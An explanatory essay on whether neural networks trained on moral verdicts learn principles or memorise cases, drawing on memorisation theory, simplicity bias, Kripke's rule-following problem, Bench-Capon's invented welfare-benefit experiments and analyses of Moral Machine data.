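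Some exceptions may be worth memorising. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, counts a label as memorised if a network usually gets it right when that example is in the training data and usually gets it wrong when only that example is left out. Suppose a collection of verdicts includes only one about separating conjoined twins when the operation will kill one of them. Suppose also that networks trained with this case give the labelled verdict 95% of the time, and networks trained without it do so 30% of the time. The difference is 0.65, which is above Feldman's example threshold of 0.5, so the verdict would count as memorised.

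This differs from memorisation in the sense used so far, because what the network learns from the single case may carry over to other cases of the same rare kind. Feldman's argument centres on this possibility. A case that occurs only once in training may never recur, or it may belong to an uncommon kind that will appear again. The learner cannot distinguish the two, so it has to fit both or lose accuracy on the uncommon kinds. In a numerical example with 50,000 kinds of case and 50,000 training examples, where the most common kind is twice as frequent as the second and three times as frequent as the third, about 17% of the examples are the only ones of their kind. A learner that did not fit them would make errors on about 7% more new cases than the best possible learner.

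The argument assumes that the other examples don't reveal the verdict on the rare one. If a general principle covered the conjoined twins, a network that had learned it would not need to memorise the case. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), says it is unclear how far such results extend to more typical data. Where they hold, they suggest that good performance on new cases requires something other than a single compact principle. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) says that memorised rare examples can help a network handle new combinations of their features. Memorising a case is therefore not always a failure to learn, but a network will also fit mistaken verdicts on rare cases.

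### Description length

We can compare a list of verdicts with a principle by counting the bits each takes to write down, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A table of 1,000 verdicts, each either "wrong" or "permissible", takes 1,000 bits if the cases are in a known order. Suppose a 50-bit rule gives the correct verdict on all but 30 cases. Picking out one case among 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so the rule and its exceptions together take about 50 + 30 × 10 = 350 bits. With 95 exceptions, listing them this way would bring the total to about 1,000 bits, the same as the table.

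The table and the rule with its exceptions give the same verdicts on the 1,000 training cases, so they have the same training loss. Cross-entropy has no term for length, so if a network learns something like the shorter form, low training loss alone can't explain why.

Models may generalise because they run out of room to memorise. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much language models can store by training them on random sequences, which contain no patterns to generalise from. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter (parameters are mostly weights). When the researchers trained models on increasing amounts of ordinary text, the models memorised individual passages until their capacity was full, and only then began to improve on new text. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model with no room left generalises because it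 has to share information between passages.

But limited capacity can hardly explain what a large model learns from fine-tuning on moral verdicts, because the model could memorise every verdict. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 1.5 billion parameters can store 5.4 billion bits, while the labels on 5,000 cases take up 5,000 bits. Even if earlier training had already filled the model, it would need to overwrite only about a millionth of what it had stored.

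Longer training is also not a reliable way to turn memorised verdicts into a principle. In some experiments a network fits its training data perfectly, performs badly on new cases for a long time, and then suddenly improves, which researchers call grokking. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, conclude that grokking happens mainly with small algorithmic datasets, and that attempts to observe it in realistic settings have so far failed.

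### Simplicity bias

A better explanation is that networks favour simple functions even when they could represent much more complicated ones. This would be an inductive bias, meaning anything that makes a learning method prefer one generalisation over others that fit the same data.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested this with seven yes-or-no features, which allow 128 descriptions. A network trained on 64 of them could label the other 64 in 2^64 ways (about 18 billion billion). If it chose among these at random, it would get half of those 64 right on average.

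The researchers first gave untrained networks random weights and recorded which function each one computed. They estimated a function's complexity by how far a standard method could compress its 128 answers. A function whose answers are all "yes" compresses very well, while one with no pattern hardly compresses at all. Each additional bit of complexity roughly halved the probability that a random network would compute a particular function, but it also roughly doubles the number of functions at that level of complexity. These two effects nearly cancel, so simple functions keep a substantial share of the total probability even though complicated ones vastly outnumber them.

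Mingard and colleagues then weakened the bias by drawing the initial weights from a wider range. After training, these networks did much worse on new inputs than the original ones when the true function was simple, and both kinds did badly when it was very complex. Because the researchers changed the bias directly, this is better evidence than a correlation between simplicity and success. They found similar patterns with two standard image datasets, though these were too large for some of their calculations. Ren also reports that networks learn simpler mappings faster, so the preference for simplicity seems to affect training as well as its starting point.

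If the seven features described acts, this bias would often lead a network to a simple principle, though not necessarily the correct one. The strongly biased networks most often learned a function simpler than the true one. For example, a network might learn "lies are wrong" and miss an exception absent from the 64 training cases.

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, object to using a bias towards simple functions to explain why networks generalise well. Classical learning theory has theorems about simplicity, but they concern the whole class of functions that a method can choose from. If that class is limited enough, performance on the training data is a reliable guide to performance on new data. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem about the simplicity of the one function that the method chooses. That function's simplicity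 also depends on the language used to describe it, and a change of language can make a long description short.

The objection is especially strong for moral principles. The principle "a lie is wrong if the person deceived has a fair claim to the truth" takes one feature to state if "fair claim to the truth" is among the inputs, but perhaps many pages if the inputs record only who said what to whom. Guarini's choice of phrases determined which principles could be stated briefly in terms of his network's inputs. In a language model, the text used in earlier training may have a similar effect by making familiar moral ideas easy to represent.

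This means that the bias Mingard and colleagues measured helps only if the correct verdicts follow a pattern that is simple for the network to represent, though it casts no doubt on the bias itself. Generalists can expect that the verdicts often do follow such a pattern. If the particularists are right, the same bias would make a network miss distinctions that a good judge would draw.

### Weighted precedents

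So far the choice has been between a principle and a list of memorised verdicts. There is also a view on which a trained network judges by precedent. A kernel machine is a program that compares each new case with its stored training cases and adds up their labels, giving more weight to the cases that are more similar. As *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (2022) explains, the closest cases are then responsible for the answer, which makes the method easy to interpret. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, proved that a network's output approaches the form

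y = Σᵢ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ) + b

as the training steps become very small. Here x is the new case, the xᵢ are the training cases, and b is the network's output on x before training. K measures the similarity between two cases by adding up the overlap of their gradients over the whole course of training. The coefficient aᵢ reflects how far the network's output on case i was from its label during that time.

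The proof applies the overlap formula repeatedly. Each step changes the output on x by an amount that depends on the gaps and the overlaps, and the final output is the starting output plus all these changes. Domingos concludes that a network's weights are in effect a superposition of its training examples. On this view, a network trained on verdicts resembles the casuist. The critics ask which likenesses matter, and in the network the overlaps determine this, although nobody chose them for their moral relevance.

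However, judging by precedent and following a principle can be the same thing. In the lying example, each of the two training lies had a gap of 0.5. The lie to a colleague overlaps with both, so its score is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0. The weight of "lie" is also 1.0, so using the weight gives the same score. Lunch with a friend gets 0.5 + 0 from the precedents, or 0.5 from the weight of "friend". Both methods compute the same sum, but the first groups it by case and the second by feature. Domingos's theorem therefore can't show that a network has precedents instead of a principle.

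The theorem also has limits. In an ordinary kernel machine, each stored case has a fixed coefficient. Here both aᵢ and b depend on the new case, so the same precedent can carry more weight in one judgment than in another, for reasons that aren't clear from the formula. Domingos extends the proof to stochastic gradient descent but leaves open whether the result holds for some other variants, or for steps too large to approximate a smooth path. In a fine-tuned language model, b is the verdict the model would have given before fine-tuning, so it includes whatever the model had already learned about lying from its earlier text.

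Domingos thinks the result casts doubt on the common view that networks discover new ways of representing their data. This seems too strong, because the similarity measure depends on the network's gradients, which change during training. If a network came to represent whether someone has a fair claim to the truth, cases alike in that respect would begin to score as more similar. The formula would still hold, and the principle would be part of what made the precedents similar.

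### What training guarantees

Of the three readings, only (a), that the network gives some verdict on every new case, is certain. Training does not guarantee (b), that a short rule describes the verdicts, because a network can fit random labels. If the training verdicts follow a pattern that is simple in terms of the features the network uses, (b) becomes likely, though the rule may have a long list of exceptions. Even then the rule may be false. For example, a short rule describes all the verdicts of the network trained on two lies, but it wrongly counts having lunch with a friend against an action.

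Reading (c) requires that something inside the network represents the rule and produces the verdicts. The three-feature network meets this condition in a simple way, since the weight of "lie" represents the standard against lying, and setting it to zero would change the score of every lie. Larger networks can represent a rule without using it to produce their verdicts. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* describes networks trained on an arithmetic task in which about 80% of the examples had false labels. The networks still recovered the correct rule internally, but their outputs did not follow it, because fitting the false labels suppressed it. Attempts to divide the networks into parts that generalised and parts that memorised showed some potential to improve performance on new examples, but the two remained deeply entangled at the level of single neurons.

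## Why the verdicts do not settle which principle is learned

A network's verdicts may follow a short rule, but the training cases alone do not determine which one. Any finite set of verdicts is consistent with many rules that disagree about other cases. Philosophers call this underdetermination.

### Plus, quus and lies

Saul Kripke gave a famous example of how past cases can fit more than one rule in his 1982 book on Wittgenstein. Suppose someone has never added a number as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", an operation that gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Every sum she has done fits quus as well as plus. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) applies this argument to language models, whose training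 data correspond to her past sums.

Suppose that no lie in the training cases deceives more than 50 people. Both "lies are wrong" and "lies are wrong unless they deceive more than 50 people" then fit the verdicts. Adding a lie to 60 people, labelled "wrong", rules out the second rule but not a similar one with a threshold of 500.

Kripke's sceptic also doubts that there is any fact about which operation the woman meant. This is less of a worry with a network, because anyone can give it a case of a lie told to 60 people and see what it outputs. But in practice nobody can test every case. Barman and colleagues similarly argue that appealing to a learner's dispositions does not settle the matter, because we would still need to know whether the disposition was for plus or for quus.

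They also report that models trained on real addition got nearly every sum right at the lengths used in training, but that their accuracy collapsed on longer numbers. Six remedies from earlier research extended the range, some considerably, but did not remove the collapse. A person who understands addition also makes slips with very long numbers, so failure alone does not show that the models had learned a different rule. A sharp drop just past the training lengths is better evidence, since slips should increase gradually with length.

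Any learner, human or artificial, therefore needs an inductive bias, as *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) explains. The simplicity bias described earlier would count against the rule about 50 people, because that rule needs an extra clause. It would help much less in choosing between the rule about lies told in one's job and the rule about a fair claim to the truth, since both are short.

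Researchers can find out which rule a bias favours by training a model on data that fit several rules and testing it where the rules disagree. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree* (2026) does this with grammar. For example, a model could learn that a verb agrees with its subject or with the nearest noun. Only sentences in which those two nouns differ in number, such as "the keys to the cabinet are missing", reveal which rule the model follows. The experiments also vary how many such sentences the training text contains.

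The choice of cases matters as much as the bias. According to *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026), Kawata and colleagues showed that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, learned a method that carried over to new kinds of data if its training data were varied enough. With less varied data, it learned a shortcut based on position that did not. The switch between the two was abrupt.

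Underdetermination also affects written principles. *Morality, Machines and the Interpretation Problem* (2021) argues that any rule can be read in an unlimited number of ways, and that a capable machine may find a valid reading that nobody wanted. For example, "Do not lie" does not specify whether a misleading silence counts as a lie, and a further rule about silences would also need interpreting.

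### The argument from a shared form of life

People nevertheless learn words, sums and moral judgments from a few examples, and mostly extend them to new cases in the same way. Wittgenstein attributed this to a shared form of life, meaning the common reactions, interests and practices that make some ways of extending the examples seem natural. Graff (2024) argues that neural networks lack this background and may therefore extend moral examples in undesirable ways.

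He imagines a care robot looking after a forgetful patient who must not eat gluten. The robot learns from examples to step in when the patient tries to order food that contains it. A person would understand that the point is to prevent harm. The robot may have learned only to react to anything that looks like bread, so when gluten-free bread comes on sale, it would stop the patient from buying it.

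According to Graff, adults teach a child that an act is wrong by using a certain tone of voice, comparing the act with familiar ones, and asking how she would feel if someone did it to her. She can follow these cues because she shares their biology and, increasingly, their upbringing. A network receives only a label. Graff accepts that a network could in principle judge as well as a good person, but argues that we could not know this in advance. The signs by which we recognise moral understanding in one another would be missing, and Wittgenstein's doubts about how a pattern continues apply to a record of correct verdicts.

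*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) makes the stronger claim that a machine that produces correct sums is not following the rule of addition at all, because following a rule requires a practice in which others can correct and justify what one does. That may be what "following a rule" means, but a machine that conformed to the right pattern in every case would still give the right verdicts, so Graff's version is more relevant to anyone deciding whether to rely on a network.

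Graff considers the objection that more training cases would solve the problem, as they largely have for recognising images and producing text. He answers that moral situations are harder to put into training examples, since the history between two people can matter, and that society keeps producing situations that no earlier example covers. He also considers the objection that people make moral mistakes too. He replies that we can correct people and see whether they have understood, whereas a network can only be retrained and gives no sign of having understood the correction.

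Graff's bread example does not establish as much as he needs. A person who had seen only bread containing gluten and had not been told about the diet might well make the robot's mistake. One example of gluten-free bread labelled "let him have it" would count against the rule about appearance. Such a contrast case works without a shared form of life, although somebody has to think of it. Graff's point about unforeseen situations still holds, because nobody can write contrast cases for products that do not exist yet.

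Besides labels, language models learn from text full of explanations, rebukes and apologies, and they can give reasons for a verdict and respond to objections. Those reasons may not be the ones that produced the verdict. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) tested two versions of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, that had been fine-tuned to make choices that gave particular weights to different attributes. When the models were asked what weights they were using, their answers correlated with the true weights at 0.54 and 0.50, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Answers from models without the fine-tuning had almost no correlation with those weights. So a model's account of its reasons can be informative, but it would be risky to treat it like a competent person's explanation.

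Perez Escobar and Sarikaya (2024) draw a more constructive lesson from Wittgenstein. In *Philosophical Investigations into AI Alignment*, they propose that whatever leads people to use rules in the same way should guide how we choose training data for machines.

### Bench-Capon's hospital benefit

A much older experiment shows underdetermination at work in trained networks. Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, wanted to know whether networks could learn legal concepts whose boundaries nobody had spelled out. With a real concept of this kind, he could not have checked what a network had learned. He therefore invented a welfare benefit for pensioners who visit a husband or wife in hospital, and wrote down its six conditions:

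- The claimant is of pensionable age, 60 for a woman and 65 for a man.
- The claimant paid contributions in at least four of the last five relevant years.
- The claimant is the patient's spouse.
- The claimant is not absent from the UK.
- The claimant has no more than £3,000 in capital.
- The hospital is within a certain distance (50 miles) if the patient is an in-patient, and beyond it if the patient is an out-patient.

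Twelve inputs recorded these facts. He added 52 noise inputs that had nothing to do with entitlement, making 64 in all. A program generated 2,400 training cases, half of which satisfied every condition. The other 1,200 were in six equal groups, each designed to fail one condition. The program filled in the remaining facts at random, so most of these cases failed other conditions too.

Bench-Capon trained three networks, with one, two and three hidden layers. On 2,000 new cases they scored 99.25%, 98.90% and 98.75%. He then tested claimants aged from 0 to 100 who met every condition except possibly the one about age. The networks with one and two hidden layers gave an output close to 1, meaning "entitled", even for very young claimants. Age and sex had some effect on the output of the network with three hidden layers, but it classed claimants who were far too young as entitled and put the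 difference between the qualifying ages for men and women at 15 years instead of five. Distance had no effect on the output of any of the three networks.

He explained the high scores with simple arithmetic. If a network has learned only the condition about spouses and treats the rest as satisfied, it correctly rejects the 200 cases designed to fail that condition. If half of the other 1,000 happen to fail it, the network also rejects those 500. Each further condition it learns accounts for the 200 cases designed to fail that condition and half of whatever is left over.

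| Conditions known | Failing cases settled | Share of 1,200 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 + 500 = 700 | 58.3% |
| 2 | 400 + 400 + 200 = 1,000 | 83.3% |
| 3 | 600 + 300 + 150 + 75 = 1,125 | 93.8% |
| 4 | 800 + 200 + 100 + 50 + 25 = 1,175 | 97.9% |

A network that had learned four conditions would therefore get only 25 failing cases wrong. It would get all 1,200 satisfying cases right and score about 99% overall, which is what the networks achieved.

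Bench-Capon checked this with new test cases in which each failing case failed exactly one condition. Accuracy fell to 72.25%, 76.67% and 74.33%. If half of these cases were eligible, a network that ignored two conditions and applied the other four perfectly would have scored 83.3%, so the networks had probably learned some of those four only roughly.

He then trained new networks on 2,400 single-failure cases. The one with three hidden layers never got much above 80%. The other two converged, and scored 97.91% and 98.08% on the single-failure test. Their outputs now depended on both conditions that the earlier networks had ignored, though imprecisely. They accepted women from about 45 and men from about 50. Both ages are about 15 years too low, but the difference between them is correct. In his graph for distance, out-patients' spouses qualified from about 40 miles instead of 50.

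On the original test, these two networks scored 99.25% and 99.00%, almost the same as before. Those scores alone could not show which networks took distance into account. The two sets of training cases came from the same six conditions, and every label was correct.

### A replication with more cases

Bench-Capon's networks were small, and 2,400 cases is not many by later standards. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, repeated the experiment with modern software, using both 2,400 and 50,000 training cases and averaging over 50 runs. They also built a dedicated test set for each of the two neglected conditions, in which the claimant satisfied all the others. A network that always assumed the condition was satisfied would score 42.5% on the test for age and sex, and 50% on the test for distance and patient type. These are the results for the network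 with one hidden layer, in per cent:

| Training cases | Ordinary test | Single-failure test | Age and sex | Distance and patient type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 ordinary | 98.97 | 72.39 | 52.14 | 50.05 |
| 2,400 single-failure | 96.13 | 90.51 | 86.40 | 85.77 |
| 50,000 ordinary | 99.80 | 80.98 | 60.22 | 64.44 |
| 50,000 single-failure | 99.64 | 98.53 | 98.51 | 97.17 |

The kind of training case mattered more than the number. Training on twenty times as many ordinary cases raised the scores on the dedicated tests only to 60% and 64%, while 2,400 single-failure cases were enough to raise both to about 86%.

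A network that ignored age and distance and learned only the other four conditions could still score about 99.8% on the ordinary test. In the replication, a claimant with random details has a 1 in 2 chance of being the patient's spouse, 1 in 2 of being in the UK, about 3 in 10 of having little enough capital, and 6 in 32 of having paid enough contributions. The chance of meeting all four conditions is about 1.4%, so nearly every case designed to fail on age or distance also fails one of these four, and the network would correctly reject it.

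Steging and colleagues also tried a simplified benefit with only the two difficult conditions and no noise. Networks of the same kind scored about 98% or more on both dedicated tests, so they could represent the conditions. They failed to learn these conditions in the full problem because the other conditions and the noise made them largely unnecessary.

The pattern also appeared with a real law. Dutch tort law requires someone to pay for damage if, among other conditions, the act was unlawful and can be imputed to that person. Steging and colleagues described cases by ten yes-or-no facts, which gives 1,024 possible cases. Networks trained on all of these were right almost every time. Networks trained on 500 cases, which covered about a third of the possibilities, still scored 98% to 99% on an ordinary test but largely ignored imputability.

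The act is imputable in all but 16 of the 128 cases in the dedicated test for imputability. The network with three hidden layers averaged 91.45% accuracy on this test but got most of those 16 cases wrong. Judging by its average output, it wrongly imposed a duty to pay in 14 of them, though its average accuracy suggests about 11 such errors.

In *Improving Rationales with Small, Inconsistent and Incomplete Data*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij later tested networks on the right to a fair trial in Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. They generated artificial cases in which 32 facts determine five legal issues, and measured the correlation between predicted and correct verdicts, with 100 as a perfect score. A network trained on 5,000 cases scored 99.49 overall but 93.09 and 94.94 on the two most complex issues. Training on single-failure cases raised these two scores to 98.34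 and 99.08. This training still helped when the researchers made some of the data inconsistent by reversing up to about 30% of the facts.

None of this work used language models, and later studies of language models asked different questions. *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2025) gave models puzzles about witnesses who accuse one another of lying. Models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet often failed, though much stronger models have since replaced them. The puzzles also stated the rule, so the models did not have to learn it from cases. *Legal Rule Induction* (2025) comes closer, since it asks models to write down the rule behind a group of similar precedents. One small model brought in irrelevant matters such as tax obligations, but fine-tuning reduced such errors. Even a model that states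 a rule correctly, however, can give verdicts that do not follow it.

In the GPT-4o experiment on attribute weights, models fine-tuned on choices from a known rule learned its weights. But an attribute with a fixed weight always counts in the same direction, so the experiment does not show whether models would also learn a condition like the one about distance.

### Whether context-dependent reasons are lost first

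Distance works the way holism about reasons describes. Living far from the hospital counts against a claim if the patient is an in-patient and in favour of it if the patient is an out-patient. Even a weak contributory standard for distance would be false, because distance does not always count in the same direction. The networks trained on 2,400 ordinary cases did no better on this condition than a network that ignored it, which might suggest that training tends to lose context-dependent reasons first.

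The way training adjusts weights gives some support to this idea. In a network without a hidden layer, cases about in-patients would push the weight on distance down and cases about out-patients would push it up, so the weight would stay near zero. A hidden layer can represent the combination, but the network has to learn it while easier features are already lowering the loss. Bench-Capon saw a similar cancellation when he trained a network in reverse, from verdicts to facts, to see which facts mattered. An irrelevant fact should come out near 0.5. Distance came out at 0.56 and patient type at 0.41, while two of the noise inputs were at 0.78 and 0.72.

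The age condition also depends on context, since the threshold differs between men and women. *Arguments, rules and cases in law* (Steging, Renooij and colleagues, 2023, with Bench-Capon as a co-author) ranks it as the second hardest of the six conditions, after distance. But context cannot explain why the networks missed it. Being older never counts against a claim, and the dedicated test contains 40 combinations of age and sex, in which sex changes the answer only at age 60. A network that ignored sex and accepted everyone aged 60 or over would have scored 97.5%. The networks trained on 2,400 ordinary cases scored between 50% and 53%, so they had failed to learn most of what age contributes regardless of sex.

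Tort law is a clearer counterexample. Breaking a statute or violating someone's right is unlawful unless there is a justification, so the effect of these facts depends on context. Imputability has no such exception and requires only that the person was at fault, or is answerable by law or common opinion. Yet the networks did much worse on imputability. (The formulas in the 2021 work swap the names of the two conditions, but the statute and the test set sizes show which is which.)

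The likely reason is that imputability seldom decided a case. Of the 912 possible cases without a duty to pay, only 16 fail on imputability alone, while 56 fail on unlawfulness alone. A training set of 500 would include about four cases of the first kind and 15 of the second.

Other learning methods also failed to learn conditions that do not depend on context. Steging and colleagues describe a program that learned accurate rules for the hospital benefit but left out the contributions entirely, although paying a contribution never counts against a claim. Together, the results suggest that learning methods are especially likely to miss a reason that reverses with context when its effects cancel out on average. They can also miss a reason that always counts the same way if few training cases depend on it.

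### From known rules to moral cases

All of these tests relied on someone who already knew the rule. Bench-Capon had written the six conditions, so he could write single-failure cases and see that the networks had missed two conditions. Without that knowledge, he points out, the four conditions that a network had learned would have seemed to be the complete rule. He expected real claims to resemble the single-failure cases, because people who obviously do not qualify seldom apply. He did not think this argument conclusive, since it assumes that claimants understand the conditions.

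Collections of moral cases may tend not to separate one principle from another, because an obviously wrong act is often wrong in several ways. A mechanic who lies to a customer about her brakes deceives her, profits from the lie and costs her money. A network could classify his act as wrong by detecting any one of these features, and a high score on similar cases would not show which one it used.

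Morality also differs from the hospital benefit in how its considerations combine. A claimant who fails one condition gets nothing, even if she meets all the others, whereas a lie that saves a life may be permissible even though it deceives someone. If people disagree about whether profit makes a lie worse, they will also disagree about the correct labels for a test of whether a network has learned that it does.

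The benefit networks, like Guarini's, were given the relevant facts already picked out. *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* (2025) argues that networks that read ordinary descriptions have difficulty generalising, because situations described very differently can have the same moral label. Its experiments used BERT, a small language model from 2018, and more capable models may well be better at recognising what such situations have in common.

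Researchers can still test one suspected principle without knowing all the others. To find out whether a network's verdicts depend on profit, they could write pairs of lies that differ only in whether the liar profits, collect people's verdicts on each pair, and compare these with the network's. Bench-Capon thought that networks might be more useful for checking such hypotheses than for suggesting them. The test could reveal that profit has no effect on a network's verdicts, but researchers would have to suspect that profit mattered before they could write the cases.

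## What networks learned from millions of Moral Machine dilemmas

Researchers can sometimes find a principle they hadn't suspected in a set of verdicts. They write down the principles they already know, train a network on the same verdicts, and look for cases where the network predicts people's verdicts much better than the written principles do. Those cases may point to something the written principles leave out. The method needs a great many verdicts, because a network trained on only a few thousand tends to predict worse than a few sensible principles.

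One of the largest collections of moral decisions comes from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide what a driverless car should do when its brakes fail. The car will kill one of two groups, and the visitor chooses which to spare. Each group has one to five members from a list of 20 characters, including a girl, a homeless person, a criminal, a female doctor and a cat. The dilemmas also vary in whether the car must swerve to spare a group and whether pedestrians are crossing legally. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The visitors chose to take part, so they may not be typical of their countries.

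Guarini's labels may have been additive from the start, but visitors to the Moral Machine could decide however they liked, including by always letting the car go straight.

### An explicit model and a network

Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, took 12,478,340 of these decisions, all about an empty car and two groups of pedestrians. They began with an explicit model in which each character i has a weight uᵢ, and the value of a side is the sum of the weights of the characters on it:

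v_side = Σᵢ uᵢ lᵢ

Here lᵢ is 1 if character i is on that side and 0 otherwise. The probability that someone saves the left side is then

P(left) = e^(v_left) / (e^(v_left) + e^(v_right))

If both sides have the same value, the probability is 0.5, and if the left side is worth 1 more, it is 0.73. This is a contributory standard in the strong form, because each character counts by the same amount in every dilemma.

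A model that gave every character the same weight correctly predicted 57.1% of held-out decisions. Letting the weights differ raised accuracy to 73.2%. Accuracy rose to 76.3% with two added principles, one that counts against saving a group if the car must swerve to do so, and one that counts against a group that is crossing illegally. A neural network with three hidden layers of 32 units, given the same facts about each dilemma, reached 77.4%.

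### The pregnant woman and the cat

To find out what the network had learned, Agrawal and colleagues looked for dilemmas in which its predictions were much closer to people's choices than the explicit model's were. In one, the car is heading for a pregnant woman who is crossing illegally, but it can swerve and kill a cat that is crossing legally. People saved the woman 77.9% of the time. The network predicted 79.7%, but the explicit model predicted 41.1%, because its penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally outweighed the extra value it gave the woman over the cat.

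Under the formula, a probability of 0.411 means that the model gave the woman's side a value 0.36 lower than the cat's. To match people's choices, her side's value would have had to be 1.26 higher than the cat's, so the model was off by 1.62.

The model could have made up this difference by giving cats a very low weight, but that weight would apply in every dilemma. In many Moral Machine dilemmas, one group is the other group plus some extra characters. If cats had a strongly negative weight, the model would predict that people would rather save a woman alone than the same woman and a cat. The fitted weight was probably a compromise between these two kinds of dilemma.

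Other large errors also involved a human on one side and an animal on the other, so Agrawal and colleagues added a feature for these dilemmas. A second group of errors concerned age. When the car was heading for a man and could swerve into a boy, people saved the man only 11.3% of the time. The network predicted 9.7% and the explicit model 41.7%.

These were two of the six types of dilemma that the Moral Machine's designers used. The other four set more characters against fewer, men against women, fit people against large people, and high-status people against low-status people. Adding all six to the explicit model raised its accuracy to 0.771, closing 0.008 of the 0.011 gap between it and the network. A gap remained on a second measure, which tests how well a model ranks decisions by likelihood.

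### Types that the experimenters built in

This is good evidence for reading (b), that a short rule describes the network's verdicts. The improved model has 28 weights, while the network has about 3,500. Agrawal and colleagues also gave the network the six types as extra inputs. This helped when there was little training data but made no difference when there was a lot, which suggests that the network could learn the types from the data.

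However, the dilemmas were designed around these types. Awad and colleagues explain that in each session of 13 dilemmas, a program generated two of each type and one at random. For a dilemma about gender, the program put female characters on one side and their male counterparts on the other. A rule about six types therefore applies to almost every dilemma, including the held-out ones. Visitors could have ignored the types, so finding that they didn't is still a discovery about people. But the network could not learn whether it matters that someone pushed a pedestrian into the road, and no held-out dilemma could have revealed this gap.

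The comparison of errors also pointed to only two of the six types, and the researchers took the other four from the experiment's design. Anyone studying a network trained on ordinary moral cases would have no such list.

Using these accuracies as evidence for (b) has another problem, because they measure how often each model agrees with people, not how often the explicit model and the network agree with each other. Two models that each correctly predict 77% of decisions could disagree with each other on as many as 46% of them. They probably disagree much less, since both mostly predict the majority's choice, but comparing them directly would be better.

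### Scientific regret minimisation

The same three researchers made this comparison the centre of their method in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, which they published in 2020. "Regret" here means the errors that a model could have avoided. Suppose that f(x) is people's real tendency to choose one side in dilemma x, g(x) is the explicit model's prediction, and y is a recorded choice, which equals f(x) plus random noise with variance σ². The model's average squared error is then

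E[(y − g(x))²] = E[(f(x) − g(x))²] + σ²

Only the first term on the right is due to the model. If researchers compare g with a network's predictions instead of recorded choices, they replace the noise with the network's errors, which shrink as the training data grow.

One dilemma shows why this helps. A car was heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, and could swerve into a dog and three cats. According to the data, 99.4% of 649 participants chose to kill the people. In 44 similar dilemmas, only 11.3% to 25.5% did so. The network predicted 16.8%, in line with the similar dilemmas. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the odd result to noise, but it is far too large for chance, which would typically shift the result by about 1.5 percentage points. Perhaps one visitor or program answered the same dilemma hundreds of times. Whatever the cause, a network with a few thousand weights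 has little room to memorise such oddities.

For this work the researchers used 15,226,477 decisions and tested every model on dilemmas that were absent from its training data:

| Model | Weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One weight for each character | 20 | 0.719 |
| With swerving and illegal crossing | 22 | 0.756 |
| With the six types | 28 | 0.760 |
| With finer types, combined with swerving and crossing | 211 | 0.768 |
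| Neural network | about 3,500 | 0.768 |

This time the six types closed only 4 thousandths of the 12-thousandths gap between the explicit model and the network. The researchers needed three more rounds of comparing errors to close the rest. The final model has 21 types, such as "pregnant women against other humans", and each type has nine weights that depend on who is in the car's path and who is crossing legally.

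Agrawal and colleagues call this final model entirely interpretable, and anyone can read its list of weights. But Guarini's test for a surveyable standard is whether someone could use it as a premise when working out what to do, and nobody could use 211 weights that way. The model with 22 weights comes much closer to meeting this test, and it achieves about 96% of the network's improvement over guessing. So a short rule covers most of what the network can predict, and covering the rest takes a long list of qualifications.

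Even the long list did not reproduce the network exactly. In one dilemma, the final model predicted that 56% of people would kill the group on the left, while the network predicted 28%, so they differed on which choice most people would make. In the data, 27% of people chose to kill that group, close to the network's prediction.

Neither model could have come close to a perfect score, because people disagree about the same dilemmas. A table that records the majority's choice in every dilemma scores 0.804, and that score is inflated because the researchers built the table from the same decisions they used to test it.

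### Exceptions that the comparison revealed

One of the qualifications concerns criminals. After the researchers added the principle that people prefer humans to animals, the explicit model began to make mistakes when the human was a criminal. If the car was heading for someone crossing legally and could swerve into a dog, Moral Machine visitors saved an ordinary man 81% of the time and a criminal 50% of the time. When the researchers repeated the test in a preregistered experiment, with their predictions recorded in advance, the figures were 89% and 65%.

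The other exception concerns children. When the car was heading for a girl crossing illegally and could hit an old woman instead, visitors saved the girl 66% of the time. With another woman added to each side, visitors saved the girl's side only 53% of the time. No model that only adds up characters can predict this, because the extra women add the same amount to both sides. If the girl was crossing legally, the extra women made almost no difference (89% without them and 87% with them). Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people excuse children for crossing illegally but hold an adult responsible.

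A follow-up experiment on children found a significant difference in three of the four conditions where the researchers predicted one. But the percentages in the published table run in the opposite direction from those in the Moral Machine data. The text describes the result as a confirmation, so two of the table's columns may be swapped.

Both exceptions fit weak contributory standards better than strong ones. Being human seems to count for less when the human is a criminal, and crossing illegally seems to count less against a group made up only of children. Neither exception requires a feature to switch between counting for and counting against saving someone, as a holist would say some features do.

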